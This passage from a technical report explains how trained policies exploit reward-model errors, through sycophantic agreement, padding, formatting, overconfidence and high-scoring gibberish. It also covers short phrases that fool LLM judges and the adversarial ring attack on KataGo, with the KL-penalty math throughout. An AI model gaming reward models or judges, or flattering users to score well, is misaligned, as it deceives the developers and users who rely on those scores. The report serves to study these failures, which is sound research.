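Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree ($A$) and those that correct ($C$). Adding up the probabilities in each group gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(C)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid C\big]}$$

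where both averages are over the reference policy's answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the last fraction, so agreement becomes more common exactly when that fraction is above 1.

For example, suppose the reference policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, and the policy agrees about 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy, it agrees about 65% of the time. If the reference policy never agrees with the belief, the odds start at zero and training has no effect.

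When $\beta$ is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the condition for agreement to increase is simply that agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. The paper calls this difference the mean reward gap. With a smaller $\beta$, rare answers with very high scores matter more than the average. Suppose that agreeing answers always score 1, while one correction in twenty scores 10 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average only 0.5, so training with a large $\beta$ increases agreement. With $\beta = 1$, training favours the few high-scoring corrections so strongly that agreement nearly disappears.

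The paper also traces the gap to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices correctly and there are enough data, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement more often than not. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because a near-certain loss affects the average far more than a narrow win. Training on these choices would slightly discourage agreement.

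To see how often the gap favours agreement in practice, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and thinks the answer is yes. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Results were similar across three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so size did not help within that range.

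The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap in these figures may reflect a preference for style rather than for agreement. The instruction to support the user could also have made the answers warmer or more assertive, and they did not control for length or tone.

The researchers tested the prediction with best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers and so raises scores without any training. With 16 answers, one that scores higher than 99% of the model's output becomes about 14 times as probable as it would be without selection, while a middling one almost never wins. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the reward gap, which they had measured on answers from a different language model. As $N$ grew, selection with the same reward model made answers more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction.

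The evidence from full training is less clear. The researchers compared a published language model before and after reward training and found more sycophancy afterwards. They did not train either version themselves, so the comparison does not show that the gap caused the increase. In the training run from *Reward Bias Substitution*, the policy did not become more likely to give in when a user challenged a correct answer. It switched to a wrong answer 65% of the time before training and 58% afterwards.

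### Formatting

Reward models and people agree most on formatting. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs in which GPT-4o had added structure. Raters had also favoured lists in the training data, choosing the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

This agreement does not show that the lists made the answers better. The questions were single sentences, to which a list is often a reasonable reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that a reward model that generally favours lists will also favour them where prose would serve better, as in an argument whose steps depend on each other. They also may not have isolated the feature cleanly. The second rewrite should have removed the added structure, but the instruction printed in their appendix is to remove agreeable language. That may be a copying error, but if GPT-4o received this instruction, the pairs differed in more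 than formatting.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024), an earlier paper that Bharadwaj and colleagues cite, covered a wider range of formats. It found that many preference models favour lists, emojis and other markers of style, and that training a policy easily amplifies these preferences.

Some of reward models' layout preferences don't come from raters' taste. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an audit of the Skywork reward model that it also used for training. The auditors edited answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a leading language model's judgements. Of the 17 features they tried, the reward model rewarded 10 that the language model disliked, including triple spaces between words, which few raters are likely to have wanted.

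### Expressed confidence

To test confidence, Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers and phrased both correct and wrong answers in two ways. One began "The answer is", and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank the confident correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the confident wrong answer.

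The researchers tested five reward models on four sets of questions. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the model ranked the plain wrong answer above the hedged one more often than the reverse. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked the hedged version higher only 2.4% of the time.

Reward models also ranked correct answers above wrong ones less often when the hedging phrase was added to the correct answer. The rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with a drop of 9.4 points for the older DeBERTa model and between 22 and 31 for the newer ones. On school mathematics, the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one almost three-quarters of the time.

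On the academic test, the same Skywork model preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. This gives little sign that the model penalises hedging mainly on questions it can answer itself, which might have justified the penalty. The test uses a single stock phrase and very short answers, so the result may not apply to a long answer that hedges only on one doubtful point.

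In another test, the researchers labelled each correct answer with low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label earned the highest score. They then checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer. The correlation ranged from almost zero for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, so the better reward models' scores contain some information about when confidence is justified.

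The preference for confident text probably starts with raters too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research that found that people who label preference data are biased against expressions of uncertainty, and other research in which people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text.

There is less evidence that training turns the preference into overconfident behaviour. In the run from *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers asked the policy how likely its answers to trivia questions were to be correct. Its average estimate was 81% before 600 steps of ordinary reward training and 80% afterwards, while it answered 56% of the questions correctly both times. The policy was already overconfident, and the training did not make it more so. Its confidence did rise when the researchers added a length penalty as an attempted fix.

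### The style of particular models

Much of the text in preference data comes from language models, and each model has habits of phrasing. Fein and colleagues asked whether reward models respond to these habits. They could not simply compare scores with how probable a given model finds an answer, because clear, conventional English is probable under every model. They needed a measure of what is distinctive, so they used

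$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x)$$

where $s_m(y\mid x)$ is the log-probability that model $m$ assigns to answer $y$, divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The value is high when the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the other models in the comparison. The researchers calculated it for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 answers, and correlated it with the scores of the five reward models.

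Most of the correlations were weak, with an average size of about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. A few were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest of which corresponds to about 14% of the variation.

The preference only loosely follows model families. Answers typical of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model in the same series as Qwen2.5-7B, had negative correlations with all five reward models, although some were close to zero. Reward models also do not necessarily favour the style of the language model they were built on. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B and 0.24 with that of Qwen2.5-7B.

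Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learned to recognise the styles of models whose answers appear often in preference data, but their test does not control for answer quality. If Qwen2.5-7B assigns unusually high probability to good answers, the scores of a reward model that judged only quality would also correlate positively with those probabilities. Testing reward models on pairs of answers edited to differ in style but not content could show whether they respond to style or quality.

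## Why does one search find strange moves and the other fluent text?

Reward models overrate both padded answers and certain strings of gibberish, but in ordinary training a policy usually finds the padding, not the gibberish. The adversary trained against KataGo found play that no good player would choose. The two searches differ in their starting points, rewards and penalties.

### Start, reward and cost

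The Go adversary started from random weights, so it began with no human habits of play. Training rewarded it for beating one fixed opponent, regardless of how elegantly it won, and never compared its moves with anyone else's.

The adversary's tree search mildly restrained its play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) explains that this kind of search approximately maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the move probabilities of the network that guides it. But on the adversary's own turns, that network was its own, and it kept changing as the adversary learned. The penalty could therefore slow a change of style but could not keep the adversary's play close to human play.

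A language policy starts as a model of human text, so its first answers are fluent. Its reward is the reward model's score, usually minus a KL penalty. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the penalty is usually added to stabilise training, preserve fluency and limit the exploitation of reward errors.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Raters judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what raters liked least. The text was still fluent because the error also reversed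 the sign of the penalty, with the effect that the penalty kept the policy close to ordinary language, as it does whether the reward is right or wrong.

The errors available to each search also differ. KataGo's remaining errors are more likely to occur in positions that self-play rarely reaches, while a reward model's errors about length and agreement occur in ordinary text, where a policy can find them without changing its writing much. The adversary's freedom explains why it could play strangely, but strange play won only because KataGo made errors in the positions it led to.

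### The best policy under a KL penalty

The previous section used a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty without deriving it. The derivation starts from the training objective, the average score minus the penalty, written $J(\pi)$ here for a single prompt $x$. The penalty contains a logarithm, and the reward can be written as one too, since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$. The two terms then combine into one:

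$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum $Z(x)$ gives one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back in gives

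$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as a Bayesian update. Such an update starts with a prior, which is the probability of each possibility before seeing the evidence, and multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Here the reference policy is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the factor. An answer that is extremely improbable under the reference policy therefore needs an extremely high score to become common.

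Without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want. They cite work on translation, summarisation and story generation in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. Collapsing to a single strategy does the Go adversary no harm, because it can win every game with the same trick.

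The formula describes where training would end if it found the best policy. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during real training.

### Long answers and gibberish at different penalties

Suppose a reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Ordinary short answers make up 90% and score 0. Long answers make up 10% and score 0.5. Gibberish has a probability of $e^{-1000}$ and scores 26.3. The table shows how often the best policy would give long answers and gibberish.

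| $\beta$ | Long answers | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | $e^{-1000}$ |
| 1 | 15% | about $e^{-974}$ |
| 0.1 | 94% | about $e^{-740}$ |
| 0.03 | over 99.99% | about $e^{-138}$ |
| 0.02 | almost none | almost 100% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the half-point lead multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{5}$, or about 148, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 16 to 1. The gibberish gets a far larger factor, $e^{263}$, but that is still tiny compared with $e^{1000}$. Long answers become the majority once $\beta$ falls below about 0.23, and gibberish does so only below about 0.026. Between those values, training produces an exploit that reads like normal text.

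Comparing the KL penalty with the gain in score gives the same result. Nats measure improbability on a natural-log scale, so each additional nat makes an answer about 2.7 times less probable. A policy that wrote only long answers would have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, which is a penalty of 0.23 points at $\beta=0.1$, and would gain 0.45 in average score. A policy that wrote only the gibberish would have a divergence of 1,000 nats, which is a penalty of 100 points, and would gain about 26.

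These figures are based on the assumptions that all answers of one kind get the same score and that training reaches the best policy. The 10% share and the half-point lead are invented. The 26.3 points come from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They are the difference between the average scores that a leading reward model gave to gibberish and to GPT-5's answers.

The probability of $e^{-1000}$ is also an assumption, though a measurement supports a figure of roughly this size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for a string of 133 tokens that a reward model would score highly. The language model Llama 2-chat gave the string they found a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. But many strings might score highly, and their total probability could be much greater than that of any single string. If the total were $e^{-500}$, most of the output would be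 gibberish when $\beta$ was below about 0.05.

The value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, because dividing every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference policy's text, but other developers may not. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, used a $\beta$ of 0.04 as an example of a strong penalty. That value is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the training method rescales the scores within each group of answers. The strong penalty delayed the collapse of training, but accuracy was significantly lower than with the paper's own method, which gives developers a reason to keep the penalty weak.

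The penalty also does little to preserve variety. It grows when a policy writes text that the reference policy rarely writes, but barely grows when the policy stops writing text that the reference policy often writes. The all-long policy has dropped nine-tenths of the reference policy's answers, yet its divergence is only 2.3 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence in both directions during training. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence used in the penalty, while the one that reflects lost variety fell much more slowly. A policy can therefore stay close to human text by the penalty's measure while every answer has the same fault.

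### Text that the policy never samples

A second barrier can keep gibberish out even when $\beta$ is zero. The reward model scores only what the policy writes during training, so the policy gets no reward for an answer it never writes.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled answers. If the policy did not change, an answer with a probability of one in a million would appear about twice in that many samples. Gibberish with a total probability of $e^{-1000}$ would appear about once in $10^{434}$ samples, so at the start of training the policy would get no reward signal from it. According to the formula, the policy should favor gibberish when the penalty is weak enough, but training may never reach that point.

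Training can still find a strategy that was very improbable at the start. An untrained Go network that chose each move at random from about 200 legal ones would have about a $10^{-230}$ chance of playing a particular sequence of 100 moves. The adversary still learned to prepare captures over that many moves, because it could start by beating weaker versions of KataGo. Each improvement changed the games it played next, which let it find further improvements.

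A text policy can drift in the same way if its score keeps rising as its text gets slightly odder. Ziegler and colleagues expected that maximising their style reward without a constraint would produce incoherent text. But training discourages this drift if the intermediate text scores badly. That may well happen on the way to high-scoring gibberish, since random tokens score far below ordinary answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier system that used reinforcement learning to attack reward models produced readable text because it searched only among responses that a language model would generate.

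Training length also matters. Common training methods limit how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, rather than from the reference policy, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance, so early stopping can also keep a policy fluent.

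### When a small divergence buys a large score

The KL penalty keeps out gibberish in the example because the answer's improbability outweighs its score. Kwa and colleagues show that this protection fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. In symbols, a score $X$ is heavy-tailed if

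$$\lim_{s\to\infty} e^{ts}\,P(X>s)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Suppose an answer from the reference policy scores above $s$ with probability $1/s^3$, for all $s$ above 1. Answers that score above 1,000 then have a total probability of one in a billion. If a new policy raises that probability to 1% and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15 points, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the total probability of answers that score above a million to one in 100,000, the average score still rises by about 15 points, and the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

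This trick takes many nats when the tail is light. If the chance of scoring above $s$ is $e^{-s}$, each of the same two changes gains about 10 points and uses about 10 nats, however extreme the scores are.

If the extreme scores come from error rather than quality, the heavy-tailed policy is no better than the reference policy, because it has changed only a tiny share of its answers. This failure is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In theory, no value of $\beta$ prevents it, because a heavy tail makes the sum $Z(x)$ in the formula infinite, so no best policy exists. Real reward models accept a limited number of inputs and cannot give infinitely high scores, so the practical danger is a tail that looks heavy over the range a policy can reach.

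Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used one of the models to score 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. They then used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring strings, and found one of 133 tokens that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy.

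That is a poor trade-off, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Zhang and colleagues later found much larger scores for gibberish, which shows that a limited search can miss very high scores. Those scores came from a different reward model with its own scale, though, so they are not evidence that the tail is heavy.

Light tails also do not protect against all reward errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to ever better answers if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They think real reward models violate the independence condition, which would explain why other researchers have seen quality fall as scores rise. A preference for padding could violate it, because padding raises the score while making the answer worse.

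### Human-regularised play

Researchers have also used KL penalties to keep game-playing programs close to human play. Jacob and colleagues trained a Go network to imitate professionals, using about 73,000 games, and then used a tree search to improve on its choices. The network alone predicted 57.8% of the professionals' moves in later games. Adding a search that stayed fairly close to the network's suggestions raised this to 58.5%, while a much looser search lowered it to 57.1%. With some settings, the search won over 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better than the network did, so a program can get stronger without playing strangely.

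Human habits matter more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players give their orders simultaneously and almost always need help from others to win. In the version without conversation, they can signal their intentions only through their moves. A program that learns its own conventions by playing against copies of itself may fail to cooperate with people.

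Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore trained programs called Diplodocus to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected reward, $\pi_i$ is that player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a policy trained to imitate human moves. The constant $\lambda$ does the job of $\beta$. At each turn, the planning method repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action $a$ according to

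$$\pi_i(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\log\tau_i(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's average reward so far and $\kappa$ shrinks as planning continues. When $\kappa$ reaches zero, this becomes $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the formula for the language policy with human play as the prior.

The comparison programs help separate the effect of starting from human play from the effect of penalizing departures from it. DORA started from random weights. DNVI started from networks that imitated human play, but it was not penalized for departing from it. Both moved away from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High, the version with the stronger penalty, became a much better player while continuing to predict human moves well. The programs also differed in their planning method during training, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Still, DNVI's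 drift suggests that starting from human play is not enough to keep behaviour human over a long training run.

Bakhtin and colleagues then entered Diplodocus-High and DORA in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with an average score of 27%, but the margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best humans. DORA ranked 32nd, with 13%.

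The penalty in Diplomacy guards against plans that work among copies of one program but can fail when the other players are people. Unlike the penalty in language training, it does not have to contain reward-model errors, because the game's rules give the correct score. Programmers have less reason to add such a penalty in Go, a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play in such a game needs no cooperation and cannot lose on average to any opponent, however strange. KataGo did not play perfectly, and the adversary was free to look for its weaknesses.

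## Can each kind of exploit be made to look like the other?

If an exploit's appearance depends on the search that found it, changing the search should change the appearance even when the victim stays the same. Researchers have tested this on reward models by letting a search produce unreadable text. The opposite test in Go would check whether more ordinary-looking play can beat the same program. Nobody has run that test cleanly, but a person has carried out the ring attack by hand, and another team has misled KataGo with boards taken from normal games.

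### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues attacked a Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. They trained a language model to raise its score, much as a developer would, but without the KL penalty and without confining the search to readable text. The attacking model learned only from the scores, without access to the reward model's weights.

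The training prompts came from 10,000 real conversations with chatbots. The researchers evaluated the method on 100 other prompts, collecting eight answers to each. They tried two versions of the method and repeated everything on a second reward model, which Skywork had built on Qwen3 8B. The table gives the average scores and the share of answers that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

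| Text scored | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: above GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first version | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second version | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The reward model scored GPT-5's story at +30.63, but it gave +43.75 to repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages.

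The random token strings all scored about equally badly. With the Llama-based model, the best of the eight strings for each prompt averaged −2.33, almost 20 points below GPT-5's average. This matters because a reward model learns mostly from readable answers, so its scores for gibberish might have been arbitrary. Some would then have been high, and finding high-scoring gibberish would have shown little. Since the reward model gives typical gibberish low scores, the search had to find a rare exception.

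The training record supports the same conclusion. In the second version, the text scored −18.15 on average before training, and only about 1% of it beat GPT-5. Removing the requirement that text be readable let the search reach the error, but the search needed training to find it.

Random tokens are an imperfect comparison because they rarely repeat, whereas the trained gibberish repeats constantly, and repetition alone might raise the score. Another test makes this less likely, at least for the first version of the attack on the Llama-based model. Zhang and colleagues cut the gibberish short at various lengths and scored what was left. Pieces of up to 1,792 tokens all averaged less than GPT-5's answers, although they were full of the same fragments. The average jumped from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to more than +30 at the full 2,048. The shorter pieces may score so badly because training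 had scored only complete answers.

On the Qwen-based reward model, the first version did as well as before and the second did slightly worse. Of the second version's 57 failures in 800 answers, 48 came from six prompts on which none of the eight answers beat GPT-5. The two reward models use different scales, so the size of the lead over GPT-5 can't be compared between them.

Fein and colleagues had also tested the Qwen-based model, and it sometimes ranked a wrong answer first because the user had suggested it. The same fixed network therefore makes errors both on readable text that agrees with the user and on gibberish, and which errors a search finds depends on the kind of text it covers. The experiment doesn't show how much each restriction mattered, because the researchers removed the KL penalty and the limit to readable text together.

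### Answers on which reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, kept the search within text that a language model would write, but changed what it was looking for. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. It trains a policy to write answers that the target scores highly and the other scores very badly, on the theory that such answers are probably poor. With both sets of scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the policy's reward is

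$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the other reward model's score, and $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers. The constant $C$ makes the second case worse than the first, so $r_2$ matters only when $r_1$ is above $T(x)$.

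The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda=10$, an answer that scores 2 with the target and 1 with the other reward model gets $2-10=-8$, while an answer that scores 1 and −1 gets $1+10=11$. If both answers pass the threshold, the search ranks the second higher, even though the target scores it lower.

This reward steers the policy away from the biases that reward models share. If both models overrate flattery, a flattering answer loses about ten times as much through $r_2$ as it gains through $r_1$. That leaves the search with faults that only the target has. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad answer if every reward model rates it highly.

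The attacks targeted three reward models that did well on an earlier version of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above another answer but an independent judge ranked it lower. Four people judged 50 samples for each method, and two language models also served as judges.

| Reward model attacked | Fault in the high-scoring answers | Success, judged by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
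|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Gemma 2 27B | They repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nvidia, Llama-Nemotron 70B | Nonsense in the middle of long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B counted far fewer of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B as successful than people did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models used as judges may overrate the same answers as the target model.

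The three attacks started from the same language model and used the same kind of reward, but their answers went wrong in different ways. Two of them, on the Skywork model and Nemotron-4 340B, also used the same second reward model. How an exploit looks therefore depends on both the search and the reward model under attack. The search sets the range of text the policy can reach, and the attacked model's particular errors determine which text in that range scores well. Consistent with this, attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

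Limiting the search to a language model's output also did not guarantee readable answers. Zhang and colleagues class Adv-RM as an attack that uses readable text, but that description fits the answers without punctuation better than the answers with nonsense in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues also ran ordinary reward training for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Across training runs on the three reward models in the table, people counted only 18% to 24% of its answers as successful attacks. Adv-RM started from the same model, so the reward for disagreement led to its odd exploits, while the plain reward led to familiar ones.

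The contrast was sharper in a simulated test, where the researchers used one reward model's scores as the true quality of an answer and trained the victims to imitate them. Under their strict standard, an attack had to score above average with the victim and near the bottom on the true measure. On new prompts, Adv-RM met this standard every time, while the overtrained policy met it 1.3% of the time. Giving the two reward models equal weight, instead of weighting the second heavily, cut Adv-RM's success on the training prompts from 93% to 16%.

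### A word or a colon

Some odd-looking exploits can be found without a long search. Zhang and colleagues cite work, including *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), in which adding a short phrase such as "Solution", or even a single colon, led language models judging answers to give high scores regardless of quality. A colon contains no flattery or information and adds almost no length, but it isn't gibberish either, since language models write colons all the time.

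This makes it different from Zhang and colleagues' strings, which are so improbable that a KL penalty can keep them out. Suppose that the reference policy opens one answer in a thousand with "Solution:". A policy that opened every answer this way and otherwise wrote as before would incur a penalty of about $6.9\beta$, the penalty for making something a thousand times more probable. Even a modest gain in score could outweigh that. An exploit can therefore look empty or silly and still be easy for ordinary training to reach.

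Zhang and colleagues also describe exploits that people built by hand from non-linguistic text and tailored to particular failures. In one, structured gibberish disrupted the template that presented answers to a judge, so that trivial models got high scores. In another, empty characters and malformed tokens exposed errors in the models that check answers during reinforcement learning. People can therefore find strange exploits of language-model judges without training a policy, although training automates the search.

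### A person plays the ring attack

The cyclic adversary learned Go from random weights, so some of its oddness may come from its training rather than from KataGo's error. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who already had a human player's habits, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and played it by hand.

Wang and colleagues describe his method as going through the same stages as the adversary's, from bait to capture. Throughout, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

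In one game, Pelrine played White against KataGo with 100,000 visits. By move 36 he had the inner group in place. At move 95, Black's best move was to complete the ring by filling its gap, but KataGo's mistake was to neglect the ring afterwards. By move 122 Pelrine had surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine also played JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. *Human games*, a page on the team's website, says he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that he later learned a newer variant of the attack and beat KataGo with it too.

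He even won after giving JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board at the start. Wang and colleagues say that a professional given nine would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. The handicap doesn't protect the program, because the ring can grow so large that the program loses more when it is captured than it gained from the extra stones.

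Other players have used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary had therefore found a plan that a person can understand and adapt to a new opponent, not just a specific sequence of moves.

Wu has watched both people and the adversary use the attack, and thinks they play it differently. The adversary appears to have memorised sequences that work against the particular networks it trained on. It follows plans that many replies would spoil, as long as those networks are unlikely to play those replies. Even in a winning position, it often blunders several times and gives the other side a way out before it wins. KataGo seldom punished such mistakes during the adversary's training, so the training did little to correct them.

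Wu's impression from watching games is that people nearly always close off every escape once they have a winning position. Before that point, he thinks most are less reliable than the adversary, because they have had less practice at keeping a program from accidentally spoiling the plan. He gives no counts. If he is right, the adversary's blunders come from the way it was trained. The ring still appears when a person plays the attack, because the attack depends on KataGo's error about rings.

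Pelrine's skill also changes the circular pattern of wins and losses. Novices beat the adversary, but they would not beat Pelrine. Top professionals presumably would, and KataGo normally beats them, so the circle remains among stronger players. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Strange moves are not enough

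Wang and colleagues ran a test in Go that resembles the random-token test for reward models. They wrote simple programs that played odd moves without learning anything. One played random legal moves, and another played random moves as close to the edge as possible. A third filled the board in a spiral from the edge, and a fourth mirrored its opponent's moves across a diagonal.

Even when the patched KataGo played without search, only the mirroring program beat it, and very occasionally. The unpatched KataGo without search lost 45% of its games as Black to the edge program, but with 4 visits it was hard for any of these programs to beat. Their wins usually depended on the extra points White receives for moving second.

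An earlier version of KataGo without search lost every game to the random and edge programs. The patch against early passing stopped those losses, so the programs' odd play seems to have won by getting this version to pass too soon. Against the strongest version, only particular odd moves worked, just as only particular gibberish did.

A cleaner test would be to train an adversary with a KL penalty for departing from human play, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with their Diplomacy programs. If it still beat KataGo, its games would show how strange the ring attack has to look. Pelrine's games are only a partial substitute, because he learned the plan from an adversary trained without that penalty.

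### Two stones that hardly matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for errors on much more ordinary boards. They took a position from an existing game and added either one stone or one stone of each colour in places where a stone achieves nothing. They then checked whether a Go program that chose a good move in the original position would choose a terrible one in the new position.

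They needed a judge to decide which stones were pointless and which moves were terrible, and used the strongest KataGo network with 800 simulations of search per position. (A simulation is roughly what this report calls a visit.) Let $V(s)$ be the judge's estimate of the chance of winning from the original position $s$, and let $s'$ be the position with the added stones. If the attacked program plays $a'$ in the new position, and $Q(s',a')$ is the judge's estimate of the chance of winning after that move, the main conditions are

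$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1,\qquad |Q(s',a')-V(s')|\ge 0.5$$

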